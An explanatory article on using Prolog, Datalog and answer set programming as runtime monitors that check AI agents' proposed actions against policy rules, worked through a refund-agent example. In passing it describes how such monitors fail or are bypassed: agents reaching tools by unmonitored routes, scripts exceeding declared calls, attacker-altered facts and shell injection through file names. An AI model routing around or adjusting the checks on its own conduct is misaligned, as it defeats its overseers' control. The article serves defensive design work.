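# Logic programming as a runtime constraint on machine decisions: limits, verification and audit

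## How a rule engine decides whether a machine may act

In logic programming, a person writes statements and rules for drawing further statements from them, and a general-purpose program, called a *rule engine*, works out what follows. The best-known logic programming language, Prolog, dates from 1972. Datalog, a smaller related language, came out of work on database queries. Either language can also be used to restrict what an automated system does. The system proposes an action, such as a payment or an email, and the rule engine checks it against written rules. The action runs only if the rules permit it.

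On 3 March 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made a similar check generally available for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool request and evaluates it against rules that security or compliance staff can write without changing the agent. The arrangement is the same, although the rules are written in Cedar, a purpose-built policy language and not a full logic language.

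### Facts, rules and queries

A *fact* is a statement the engine takes as true. For example, `shares_card(a,b)` means that accounts a and b have used the same payment card. A *rule* gives a conclusion that holds if all its conditions hold. Prolog and Datalog put the conclusion first, then `:-`, which means "if", then the conditions, with commas for "and". Names that begin with a capital letter are variables and can stand for anything, so `linked(X) :- known_fraud(X)` means "X is linked to fraud if X is a known fraud account". All the rules that govern one deployed system make up its *rule set*, or policy.

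A *query* is a question to the engine. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which presents an expert system for Danish traffic law, defines an answer as a choice of values for the variables that makes the query follow logically from the program. The answers to `linked(X)` are therefore all the linked accounts, while `linked(a)` has no variable, so its answer is yes or no.

Rule engines can work in two directions. *Backward chaining* starts from the question and searches for rules and facts that prove it. To answer `linked(a)`, the engine looks for a rule whose conclusion has that form, then tries to prove the rule's conditions. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) counts this goal-first search among the features a language must have to be Prolog. *Forward chaining* starts from the facts and adds conclusions until nothing new follows, as Datalog engines usually do. Given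 `known_fraud(c)`, the engine adds `linked(c)` even if nobody has asked about c. Both methods produce a *derivation*, a human-readable chain of the rules and facts that led to the answer.

A rule engine needs a convention for negation, because nobody writes down everything that is false. Under *negation as failure*, the engine treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* gives the example of a family database with a rule for cousins. Prolog reports that Elizabeth and Asterix are not cousins because it finds no proof that they are. The broader idea that anything the facts and rules do not yield is false is called the *closed-world assumption*. *Declarative Traffic Engineering for Low-Latency and Reliable Networking* (2025) illustrates it with a toy program that counts a city as romantic if it is rainy and close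 to the sea, or if it is Paris. The program returns Pisa and Paris but not London, because it contains no fact stating that London is rainy.

*Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* defends negation as failure against the view that it is a hack. A programmer who writes rules for "cousin" means to define the relation, so two people whom the rules do not yield as a pair are not cousins. Körner and colleagues add that Keith Clark gave the method a sound logical reading in 1978. The defence is good when the records are complete, but the method produces wrong answers when they have gaps. *Efficient Description Logic Reasoning in Prolog* (2009) demonstrates this with the family of Oedipus, where the facts establish whether some relatives killed their fathers but not whether others did. A Prolog program with negation as failure treats every relative without a recorded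 patricide as innocent, so it answers yes to a query that the facts do not support. A payment check has the same weakness, because "no proof of fraud" can mean a clean account or a missing record.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets a software agent handle refund requests, and wants to keep money away from accounts with ties to fraud. Four rules will do:

```
linked(X) :- known_fraud(X).
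linked(X) :- shares_card(X,Y), linked(Y).
deny(refund(X)) :- linked(X).
allow(refund(X)) :- not deny(refund(X)).
```

The shop's records supply four facts, in this order:

```
shares_card(a,b).
shares_card(b,a).
shares_card(b,c).
known_fraud(c).
```

Under these rules, an account is linked if it is a known fraud account or shares a card with a linked account. The shop refuses refunds for linked accounts and allows them for all others. Each of the shop's queries names a specific account, so X already has a value when the engine reaches the "not" in the last rule.

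A customer now asks for a refund to account a, which the shop should refuse because a is linked to a known fraud account, c. Account b has used the same card as c, and a has used the same card as b, so both are linked. Because a has never shared a card with c directly, a rule that looked only one step away would have allowed the refund. The second rule catches the link because it refers to itself and can therefore follow a chain of any length. The first two facts record the same link in both directions. A human reader can easily ignore this repetition, but some engines cannot, so whether an engine reaches the right answer, or any answer, depends on how it searches.

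AWS's documentation also uses a refund example, in which a single Cedar rule lets the user "refund-agent" process a refund only if the amount is below $500. The gateway needs only the request to apply this rule. The fraud rules need facts about other accounts, any number of steps away, and conditions like these justify using a language with self-referring rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes that case for AI agents generally. For example, an email may depend on a message, which depends on the result of a tool call, which depends on a document that an attacker wrote. Checking only the email would miss the attacker's influence.

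### From proposal to release

The *monitor* enforces the rules. It intercepts a proposed action, consults the rule engine, and releases or blocks the action. OASIS, a standards body for business software, makes a useful separation between the policy enforcement point, which is the monitor, and the policy decision point, which is the engine. The engine decides whether to allow the action but cannot release or block it, and the monitor only carries out that decision.

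For the refund, the agent proposes `refund(a)` by calling the payment tool, and the monitor suspends the call before any money moves. The monitor then turns the situation into facts: the action and its arguments, the requester's identity, and the relevant records, here the card and fraud lists. It queries the engine, which returns a verdict with a derivation. The monitor then either passes the call on to the payment tool or stops it.

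The facts must be current when the engine runs, so FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, holds each query until the engine has processed every recorded event that could have influenced the action. The agent must also be told of a refusal, because otherwise it may carry on as though the action had taken effect (*Kairos*, 2026). For rules that set a numerical limit, such as "at most one refund per order", *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts each attempt against the limit before the tool runs, even if the attempt then fails. The payment may have gone out despite an error message, so a retry that didn't count against the limit might pay twice.

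The rule engine checks each action before the machine takes it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies this idea to the low-level requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system, and contrasts it with approaches that observe events and react afterwards. If a shop's system refunds a fraudster, an alarm five minutes later is of limited use.

### When no rule matches

A rule set can yield a denial, a permission, both, or neither, and the monitor needs an instruction for each case. When it yields both, the monitor usually follows *deny-overrides*, under which a single denial blocks the action regardless of any permissions. Suppose the shop adds a rule that long-standing customers always get their refunds, and account `a` belongs to one. The engine now derives both `allow(refund(a))` and `deny(refund(a))`, so the monitor blocks the refund. Cedar and the policy language of Ammanaghatta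 Shivakumar and colleagues both use deny-overrides.

If the rules neither permit nor forbid an action, someone has to choose a default. Under *default allow*, the action runs unless a rule forbids it, while under *default deny*, it runs only if a rule permits it.

| The engine derives | Default allow, deny-overrides | Default deny, deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|
| a denial only | block | block |
| a permission only | release | release |
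| both | block | block |
| neither | release | block |

The two defaults differ only in the last row, which covers new and unforeseen actions. Suppose the refund agent gains a tool for changing a customer's email address and proposes `change_email(a)`. None of the four rules mentions email addresses. With default allow, the change goes through, and a fraudster may have taken over an account. With default deny, the monitor blocks it, along with every legitimate email change, until somebody writes a rule. AWS chose default deny for Cedar, and the AWS Security Blog describes the gateway as blocking everything until a policy permits it. Palumbo and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys their monitor. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to decide any request that the prepared profile does not cover, and the monitor stores the decision for repeated requests in the same run.

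A rule set can contain a default of its own, separate from the monitor's setting. The fourth refund rule permits any refund for which the engine finds no denial, so the "neither" row never applies to refunds, and switching the monitor to default deny does not affect them. If the record `shares_card(b,c)` is missing, the engine finds no link and derives a permission for account a, and the monitor releases the money under either setting. To get default deny for refunds, the shop would have to rewrite the rule so that it requires positive evidence, such as a completed identity check.

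An action that the rules neither permit nor forbid is different from one that the engine failed to evaluate. The OASIS access-control standard has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. A request that no rule covers gets NotApplicable, while Indeterminate means that the evaluation failed. A monitor that treats the two alike will apply a default meant for unforeseen actions to checks that failed partway through.

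### Where the monitor comes from

The idea of the monitor dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and feared that a hostile user with permission to write programs could take over the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by any program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list is in effect a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might reach along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

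Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then assessed a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement whenever it worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The system also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine in full, and testers had broken into it repeatedly. By the same standard, a four-line rule set is easy to examine, the engine that runs it is harder to examine, and a large language model can hardly be examined at all.

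What can a monitor enforce, even a perfect one? Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), answered this for monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor sees one run of the system. It has no information about other runs that might have happened, or about future steps. Write T(r) for "run r passes the monitor's test". The policy can then demand only that every run pass T taken by itself, and T has to obey two further conditions, in which p is a partial run, pr is p followed by r, and r[..i] is the first i steps of r:

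- if T(p) is false, then T(pr) is false for every r;
- if T(r) is false, then T(r[..i]) is false for some i.

The first condition means that no later step can correct a violation. The monitor cannot let one pass and wait, because the system might stop right there. The second means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps, since the monitor has to intervene at a definite moment. Policies that meet all these demands are *safety properties*, which require that some identifiable bad thing never happen. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that access rules based on a system's history are safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

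A monitor can enforce "no refund to a linked account", which is a safety property. It cannot enforce "every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one", which is not a safety property because the refund may still come however long the customer has waited. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Strict secrecy is not a safety property either, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the system would have sent in other runs, where the secret was different. Monitors that guard secrets therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks some harmless messages.

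A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, a rule may require that nobody wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can easily recognise a violation but cannot prevent one, because it cannot stop the clock. If the limit is instead counted in program steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

Monitors today mostly block a single action and let the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting a monitor notify the system instead of always halting it does not change which policies it can enforce. A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more. *Kairos* holds an agent's outgoing effects in a staging area and validates them before they become final, so its monitor can enforce strictly more properties than one that can only allow or halt. A shop could hold doubtful refunds in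 the same way until the next update of its fraud list.

### Two conditions for any guarantee

All of a monitor's guarantees depend on two conditions. Palumbo and colleagues state them for their own system, but they apply equally to any other.

Under *complete mediation*, every action that the rules cover passes through the monitor before it takes effect. If the refund agent can also issue store credit through a second tool that nobody has connected to the monitor, it can do so without being checked against the four rules. Schneider saw this difficulty in his ban on sending messages, which holds only if its author has found every way the system can send one, including any deep inside it. The AWS Security Blog says that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so it does not cover an agent that reaches the same tool by another route. *Kairos* objects more broadly to monitors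 placed where agents call their tools, because these detect only the actions that an agent declares. An agent can use a permitted tool to start a script that does much more than the call declared. *Kairos* proposes isolating the agent and putting the monitor on the only channel out.

The other condition is that the facts are true, which Palumbo and colleagues call *faithful observation*. An engine reasons correctly from whatever facts it receives, even false ones. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may send a report only to the address listed in a company directory. If an attacker has altered the directory, the monitor applies its rule correctly and the report still goes to the attacker. Missing facts can do as much damage as false ones, and the rules determine whether a missing fact leads the engine to allow an action or refuse it. An extra `shares_card` fact makes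 the shop refuse an honest customer, who will complain, while a missing one makes it pay a fraudster, who won't report the mistake.

Even a monitor with full coverage and accurate facts will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, and it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

### Three ways to build the check

Designers disagree about how the monitor should decide whether to allow an action. Some favor a general logic language such as Prolog, which can express almost any condition, with caps on the steps, time and memory that each check may use. Others favor a restricted language such as Datalog, which leaves out the features that could make a check run forever, so every check finishes. A third group favors a learned judge, a trained model that reads the proposed action in context and decides whether it is acceptable. *Tether* (2026), which itself proposes a formally verified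 monitor, reports that many agent systems in production already use a second language model this way.

The disagreement is about several questions. If a check reaches its cap before the engine has an answer, should the action run? How much work does it take to establish that hand-written rules mean what their authors intended, and does that burden outweigh the errors of a model that needs no rules? How far has enforcement reduced harmful actions in tests with AI agents, and how much useful work did it block? Once a system is in operation, who can change the rules, and how could an outsider confirm months later that a given decision followed from them?

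## The case for a general logic language with limits at run time

The refund rules so far involve only accounts and the links between them. A working refund policy soon needs more. A customer may return several items at once, so the request contains a list, and if refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, the rules must add up the prices. In Prolog, three more lines cover all of this:

```
total([], 0).
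total([item(_,Price)|Rest], T) :- total(Rest,S), T is S+Price.
deny(refund(X,Items)) :- total(Items,T), T > 500, not approved(X,Items).
```

Square brackets hold a list, the bar splits a list into its first element and the rest, and an underscore stands for any value. The total of an empty list is 0, and the total of any other list is the price of its first item plus the total of the rest. The last line blocks a refund above $500 unless someone has approved it.

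The argument for a general language is that real policies need lists and arithmetic, and that a language without them only moves the work elsewhere. A programmer would compute a total in ordinary code outside the rule set and pass the result to the engine, so people reviewing the rules would not see how it was calculated. *Euclid-MCP* (Bogliolo, 2026) models an IT security policy in which staff may deploy code to production only if their role ranks at level 6 or higher and carries the permission, directly or by inheritance from another role. Other rules flag people who have not logged in for more than 90 days, and people who can both deploy code and approve the deployment. In Leanpub's *LLM Logic Guardrails*, Prolog rules take a whole investment recommendation, including the client's age, risk tolerance and share of each asset, and return a list of errors. A rule can also check a plan, which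 is a list of actions, by applying the actions one by one to a description of the world and rejecting the plan if any state along the way breaks the policy.

The drawback of a general logic language is that some queries never finish. Supporters can reply that such queries are rare and that a limit on time or depth will stop them. Any engine in service needs a time limit anyway, because even a query that would eventually finish can take too long to be useful, for example when a customer is waiting at the till.

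### How Prolog searches

Prolog keeps a list of goals still to prove and always works on the leftmost one. It searches the rules and facts from top to bottom for one whose conclusion matches the goal. The matching step, *unification*, looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. `linked(X)` unifies with `linked(a)` by setting X to a, while `known_fraud(c)` and `known_fraud(a)` do not unify. If the match is a fact, Prolog removes the goal from the list. If it is a rule, the rule's conditions replace the goal at the front of the list.

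When nothing matches, Prolog *backtracks*. It returns to the most recent point where it had another rule or fact to try, undoes everything since, and tries the next one. The search is *depth-first*, so Prolog follows one line of attempt to its end before trying another.

For the refund to account a, the search runs as follows:

```
linked(a)
  known_fraud(a)         fails
  shares_card(a,Y)       Y = b
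  linked(b)
    known_fraud(b)       fails
    shares_card(b,Y)     Y = a   (Y = c is still to try)
    linked(a)
      known_fraud(a)     fails
      shares_card(a,Y)   Y = b
      ...
```

Prolog tries the same rules and facts in the same order for the second `linked(a)` as for the first, so the search alternates between a and b until memory runs out or a limit stops it. The fact `shares_card(b,c)` would complete the proof almost at once, but Prolog tries it only if the inner `linked(a)` fails, and that goal never finishes. Prolog therefore does not reach a conclusion that follows from the rules.

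If the records listed `shares_card(b,c)` before `shares_card(b,a)`, the same query would succeed immediately. A database update that only reorders the records can therefore turn a correct refusal into a runaway check.

Reordering does not help honest customers. Suppose d and e are a couple who share a card, neither has any tie to fraud, and the records hold their link in both directions. To prove `linked(d)`, Prolog tries `linked(e)`, which leads back to `linked(d)`, and it has no other fact to try. The right answer is no, but Prolog can answer no only after every attempt has failed. The rule that allows refunds depends on that failure, so the couple never get a decision. If the shop records every shared card in both directions, the same thing happens to every honest account that shares one, and runaway queries become common.

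Loops were less common in the sample that *PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) examined. Of 400 synthetic reasoning exercises about people and animals, 15 (just under 4%) would send Prolog into a loop if the program used ordinary negation as failure. The exercises are weak evidence about company policies, whose loops depend on the data as much as on the rules, but a shop that handles thousands of refunds a day could not ignore a rate like that.

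### Why nobody can screen out runaway queries in advance

It would be convenient to test each query first and run only those that finish. No program can do this correctly for every query. Suppose somebody had written one, `halts(P,D)`, which always finishes and succeeds exactly when program P finishes on input D. Somebody else could then add three rules:

```
contrary(P) :- halts(P,P), loop.
contrary(P) :- not halts(P,P).
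loop :- loop.
```

Suppose `contrary` is run on the text of this whole program, called c. If `halts(c,c)` succeeds, which means the program should finish, the first rule moves on to `loop` and the program never finishes. If `halts(c,c)` fails, which means the program should never finish, the second rule succeeds and the program finishes. The test is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

The argument comes from work that Alan Turing published in 1936 and applies to every *Turing-complete* language, meaning one that can express any computation. Prolog is Turing-complete because its terms can represent a memory of any size and its rules can rewrite that memory one step at a time.

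The result still allows tools to prove that particular programs terminate. For instance, `total` calls itself on a shorter list each time, so it must stop on any finite list. A cautious tool could accept rules like that one and reject any it cannot prove will terminate, but it would also reject some harmless rules. Datalog builds a restriction of this kind into the language. Those who want the full language need another way to deal with loops, and there is a good one for loops like the one between a and b.

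### Tabling

Under *tabling*, the engine stores every call it has made in a table, along with the answers found so far. When the same call comes up again, the engine sets that branch aside instead of restarting the call, uses any answers already in the table, and goes on to the next alternative. If new answers turn up later, it resumes the branches that were waiting for them. In SWI-Prolog, a widely used version of the language, the line `:- table linked/1.` turns on tabling for `linked`.

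With tabling, the query about account a begins as before. The engine records `linked(a)` in the table, then `linked(b)`, and then reaches `linked(a)` again. The table shows that this call is already in progress and has no answers yet, so the engine suspends the branch and tries Y = c. `linked(c)` succeeds because c is a known fraud account. This proves `linked(b)`, which in turn proves `linked(a)`. The engine then resumes the suspended branch, finds only `linked(b)` again, and stops.

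In the couple's case, `linked(d)` calls `linked(e)`, which calls `linked(d)` again. No alternatives or pending answers remain, so the engine closes both tables empty. It can then report that d is not linked, and the couple get their refund. The order of the records no longer affects either result. In *Abduction in Well-Founded Semantics and Generalized Stable Models via Tabled Dual Programs*, Alferes and Pereira describe tabled logic programming as more declarative than Prolog for this sort of reason, and cite its successful use in parsing, program analysis and model checking.

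Tabling guarantees an end only if the number of different calls and answers is finite. The shop has a finite number of accounts, so `linked` is safe. Suppose, however, that the shop wants to know how many steps separate an account from fraud, so that it can refuse only the close ones:

```
steps(X,0) :- known_fraud(X).
steps(X,N) :- shares_card(X,Y), steps(Y,M), N is M+1.
```

Account a is two steps from c. It is also four steps away by the route a, b, a, b, c, and six steps away by a longer one. Each number is a new answer, so the table keeps growing. Some engines can keep only the smallest number for each account, which stops the growth in this case. That does not help with a rule such as `approved(X) :- approved(manager(X))`, which makes X's request depend on the approval of X's manager. The engine evaluates the rule for a, then `manager(a)`, then `manager(manager(a))`. Each call is larger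 than the last, so the table never contains a repeat. Nothing in the rule ends the chain at the chief executive, so only a limit can stop the engine.

The strongest case therefore combines tabling with a limit at run time. Tabling handles cycles in the data, which a shop cannot avoid. The limit stops rules that build ever larger terms, since such rules are usually mistakes.

### Exceptions and duties

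Policies are full of exceptions, and *answer set programming* (ASP), a close relative of Prolog, is designed mainly to handle them. ASP looks for whole sets of conclusions that fit all the rules together, called answer sets, rather than trying to prove one goal at a time. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a default: X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot derive that X is a penguin. ASP also has *integrity constraints*, which are rules with no conclusion that eliminate any answer set where all their conditions hold. The constraint `:- pay(X), linked(X)` would discard every set that includes paying a linked account.

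Constraints are useful when a system has to choose a combination of actions. If the shop must decide each night which of 40 pending refunds to pay from a fixed budget, it has about a trillion (2^40) possible selections. ASP solvers learn from each failed attempt and skip most of the selections. But many such problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and a solver that is certain to finish may still finish too late. A monitor that checks refunds one at a time rarely needs such a search.

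Ishay and Lee had five language models write ASP programs for logic problems and correct them using the solver's messages. Average accuracy rose from 51.3% to 78.0%, with the largest gains on big puzzles. But accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4% on *BoardgameQA*, which requires settling conflicts between rules by stated priorities. Of the benchmarks tested, this one is the most similar to a policy with ranked exceptions, so the result gives no reason to expect ASP to improve policy decisions when the priorities are already explicit.

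The larger benefit for policies may be writing the priorities down. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses a policy language that translates into ASP and separates strict rules from *defeasible* ones, which begin with "normally" and admit exceptions. The shop could state that linked accounts normally get no refund, that accounts cleared by an investigator normally do, and that the second rule takes precedence. If the shop left out the precedence, a cleared but linked account would produce two answer sets, one permitting the refund and one forbidding it. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a flaw in the policy, and a solver can find it before the policy is used.

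The same language has *obligations*, which are actions an agent must perform. In standard deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, forbidding an action is the same as obliging someone not to do it, and every obligatory action is also permitted (*PolicyKG*, 2026). The language that Tummala and Inclezan use does not assume these rules, so a carelessly written policy can make an action both obligatory and forbidden.

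Tummala and Inclezan add a system of penalties for emergencies in which every available plan breaks some rule. A self-driving car can reach its goal by driving on while pedestrians cross, or by entering a street marked "Do not enter" and then keeping to the speed limit. An earlier planner treated these plans as equal because they were equally long. Penalties range from 1 to 3 points, and driving 20 mph over the limit on the last stretch of the second route adds 3. But driving on past the pedestrians and entering the street carry 3 points each, so the two original plans still tie if the first route meets no red light. Tummala and Inclezan offer the scale only as an illustration and refine the penalty for ignoring pedestrians. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) likewise penalizes violations that a stricter program would rule out. Penalties help an agent choose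 between bad plans, but a monitor would also need a threshold above which it blocks.

Machine ethics researchers began using logic programs to choose actions some years earlier. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya published "Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic" in 2007, and the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists it with several successors, including their book *Programming Machine Ethics*. In their approach, a program works out the consequences of hypothetical actions, discards those that break a constraint, and ranks the others by preference. This relies on *abduction*, reasoning from a goal back to assumptions that would bring it about. The same line of research also produced methods for tabling abduction, such as the one in *Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abductions and Updates* (2014). These programs differ from a monitor, which restrains an agent whose judgement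 may be poor, because they model the agent's own moral judgement.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, implement obligations and exceptions in a monitor. In one of their examples, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment on its own, but a higher-priority permission lifts the ban if the agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. The payment may then create a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days, and a *dispensation* waives the duty if the other party is exempt. The monitor blocks whatever no rule permits, and it treats a timeout or any other failure as a refusal. The monitor cannot make the agent file the report, for the reason Schneider gave about the seller who has taken payment, but it records the duty with its deadline and raises an alert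 if the agent misses it.

Each decision took under 10 milliseconds on a single machine. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the prototype through worked examples, not trials with agents, and the prototype only simulates the credential check. They also argue that engines like Cedar, where a prohibition always overrides a permission, cannot express such policies. This is overstated for a single exception, because a policy author can write the exception into the prohibition, as the $500 rule does with `not approved`. Separate priorities are more useful when different departments own the two rules and neither may edit the other's.

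The prototype also weakens the case for a general language. It runs on RDFox, which derives the consequences of its rules when it loads them and then mostly looks up answers, so exceptions, duties and waivers evidently do not require Prolog. Lists, open-ended arithmetic and plans are harder to fit into such an engine, so the case for a general language depends mainly on how many policies need them.

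### Prolog systems for language models

Most Prolog systems built around language models are advisory. For example, the server that Mensfelt and colleagues built offers Prolog to a model as a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The model translates a problem into a Prolog program, runs a query and decides what to do with the answer. By default, a query may run for 30 seconds and go a million levels deep. If it hits the depth limit, it returns the answers found so far, with a flag, and the model can try again with a higher limit. This is reasonable for a calculating aid, but in a monitor it would let the agent adjust the check on its own conduct.

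GPT-4.1 answered 76.2% of the 400 exercises correctly by itself and all of them with Prolog. Models that reason at length before answering did almost as well without Prolog, with o4-mini scoring 99.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 100%. Mensfelt and colleagues then collected 200 exercises on which ordinary negation as failure would loop or give an unintended answer. On these, the models with Prolog scored 99% and 100%, and the reasoning models scored 94% and 95%. The prompt for the Prolog version explained how to encode the unusual negation, which accounts for some of its success. The server is also poorly suited to running rules from untrusted sources, since Mensfelt and colleagues note that its sandbox "is not a security boundary".

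Bogliolo's system answers questions about policies in a similar way, but it accepts only a small rule language, without lists or "or", and translates it into Prolog. In a test with 1,053 facts about users and their permissions, a small model with the engine answered all five questions correctly, while the same model alone and a much larger one each answered two correctly. Both had done well on problems of 5 to 15 facts. Five questions are very few, and two of them asked for a count of users, which any database can supply. The shop's two `linked` rules are valid in Bogliolo's language, and without tabling they would loop until they hit a default limit, either a depth of 30 or a time of 30 seconds, even though Bogliolo says that every query in the language has a finite proof. The depth limit would also stop the engine from following a real chain of fifty shared cards.

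*From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) presents ValidLLP4LLM, a system that checks statements rather than actions. A language model answers a question, such as what illness a patient has, and also turns the relevant medical knowledge into rules. Each rule has labels such as time, source and certainty. The engine marks the answer as confirmed unless the rules defeat it, but it cannot block anything. Galitsky measured the detection of false answers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses false answers or raises false alarms. On two sets of questions, the best version scored 0.85 and 0.81, against 0.62 and 0.57 for plain logic programming. Each set had 1,000 answers, 2% of them false, so each score rests on about 20 false answers, which Galitsky made by adding random, incompatible details.

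On a harder set of invented patient stories, the score fell from 0.39 with plain logic programming to 0.33 with the full system, although Galitsky calls this a modest improvement in the paper's text. Galitsky also had twelve people judge answers before and after seeing the engine's report, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. Some of that gain may come from looking at each answer a second time.

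DeepClause, an open-source project, gives Prolog more control. Its *Loops?* argues that any agent workflow should be easy to write in a Turing-complete language, and presents a Prolog dialect for this. The program fixes the order of the agent's steps and the type of each result, so a step that must return a whole number cannot return "several". Within a step, the model chooses which of its tools to use and supplies their inputs. Each tool is a Prolog rule, so an author can add a condition that must hold before the tool runs, and the engine can block the action if it doesn't. The tutorial's example, a program that looks for security holes in code, has no such condition and lets the model run any shell command in a sandbox. Its tool for reading files pastes the file name between quotation marks in a shell command, so a file name that contains a quotation mark could insert a second command.

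A separate analyser from the same project checks for dangers like this before a program runs. DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* describes about 200 lines of Prolog that mark user input and model output as untrusted, follow them through the program, and warn if they can reach a dangerous operation such as a shell command. From that description, the analyser should catch the file-name problem, but it examines each rule separately and so misses data that passes from one rule to another. It also only issues warnings. DeepClause reports no measurements for either the language or the analyser.

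An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, proposes a stricter arrangement, in which an agent must formally prove that its planned actions are safe before it gets permission to carry them out. The agent would have to search for the proof, and that search may never end. The monitor would only check the finished proof, which takes a finite number of steps, so it would have no runaway queries.

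In the refund example, the agent would have to prove that an account is not linked to fraud. For the couple, it could submit the set of accounts d and e. The monitor would check that the set includes the account in question, that no account in the set shares a card with one outside it, and that the set contains no known fraud account. No such set exists for account a, because shared cards link a to b and b to c.

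## The case for rule languages that always finish

A time limit stops a runaway check but does not produce an answer, so the couple who share a card would still have no decision. The alternative is a language in which every check finishes on its own. Because this holds for any rules written in the language, nobody has to prove it again when a colleague adds a rule or a customer adds a card.

Datalog guarantees that programs finish by restricting Prolog. An argument must be a plain constant or a variable, so `linked(a)` is legal, but `approved(manager(a))` and lists are not. Every variable in a rule's conclusion or in a condition with "not" must also appear in one of the rule's ordinary conditions. A rule can therefore only pass on values that the facts or rules already contain.

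The two `linked` rules meet these restrictions as they stand. The other two refund rules do not, because `refund(X)` is a compound term and because the X in the fourth rule appears only after a "not". If the monitor supplies each request as a fact, such as `asks_refund(a)`, the shop can rewrite them:

```
deny_refund(X) :- asks_refund(X), linked(X).
allow_refund(X) :- asks_refund(X), not deny_refund(X).
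```

### Why every check ends

The meaning of a Datalog program without negation is the smallest set of facts that includes the given facts and everything the rules derive from that set. An engine can compute this set in rounds, each time applying every rule to all the facts it has and adding the conclusions, until a round adds nothing new.

Suppose the facts and rules contain n different constants and p predicates (names of relations, such as `linked`), and no predicate takes more than k arguments. The proof that the engine stops is short:

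1. A predicate has at most k places, and each place can hold any of n constants, so the predicate has at most n^k possible facts.
2. All the predicates together have at most p × n^k possible facts. No rule can introduce a new constant, so this number stays fixed.
3. The engine never removes a fact, and every round except the last adds at least one. There can be at most p × n^k rounds before the last.
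4. Each round ends too, because a rule with v variables can be filled in at most n^v ways.

For the two `linked` rules and the shop's four facts, n is 3, p is 3 and k is 2, which allows at most 27 facts. The engine needs four rounds:

| Round | Facts used | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `known_fraud(c)` | `linked(c)` |
| 2 | `shares_card(b,c)`, `linked(c)` | `linked(b)` |
| 3 | `shares_card(a,b)`, `linked(b)` | `linked(a)` |
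| 4 | `shares_card(b,a)`, `linked(a)` | none, since `linked(b)` is already there |

The pair of records that sent Prolog into an endless loop only makes this engine repeat one conclusion. For the honest couple, no round produces `linked(d)` or `linked(e)`, so the engine stops and they get their refund. The order of the records doesn't matter, because each round uses all of them.

By the same counting argument, a Prolog system with tabling finishes on every Datalog program, so the guarantee comes from the restrictions on the rules and doesn't depend on whether the system searches forward from the facts or backward from the query.

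Two refinements make the method practical. *Semi-naive evaluation* uses only conclusions that involve at least one fact from the previous round, so the engine does not derive `linked(c)` again every time. The *magic sets* method deals with a different waste: a shop with a million accounts does not want to work out every link in order to decide one refund. It rewrites the rules so that forward chaining stays close to the question. For a refund to account a, it adds:

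```
relevant(a).
relevant(Y) :- relevant(X), shares_card(X,Y).
```

It then adds the condition `relevant(X)` to both `linked` rules, so the engine considers only accounts reachable from `a`. The rewritten rules are still Datalog, so their evaluation finishes.

### Negation in layers

Negation makes the order in which rules are applied matter. If the engine applied the `allow_refund` rule in the first round, it would find no denial for account `a`, because it would not yet have derived `linked(a)`. It would permit the refund and then, a few rounds later, derive the denial as well.

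*Stratified negation* prevents this by giving each predicate a level. The predicate in a rule's conclusion must be at least as high as those in its ordinary conditions, and higher than those in its negated ones. The engine completes each level before it starts the next. In the refund rules, `allow_refund` goes on level 1 and everything else on level 0. The engine therefore derives `deny_refund(a)` before it starts level 1, finds that fact there, and does not derive `allow_refund(a)`.

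The method yields exactly one answer. The engine derives every fact of a given kind before it tests whether one is missing, so the result of the test cannot change. Each level then behaves like a program without negation, which has a single smallest set of conclusions. The evaluation finishes because there are finitely many levels and each one finishes, for the reason given above.

Some rule sets cannot be arranged in levels:

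```
trusted(X) :- customer(X), not suspect(X).
suspect(X) :- customer(X), not trusted(X).
```

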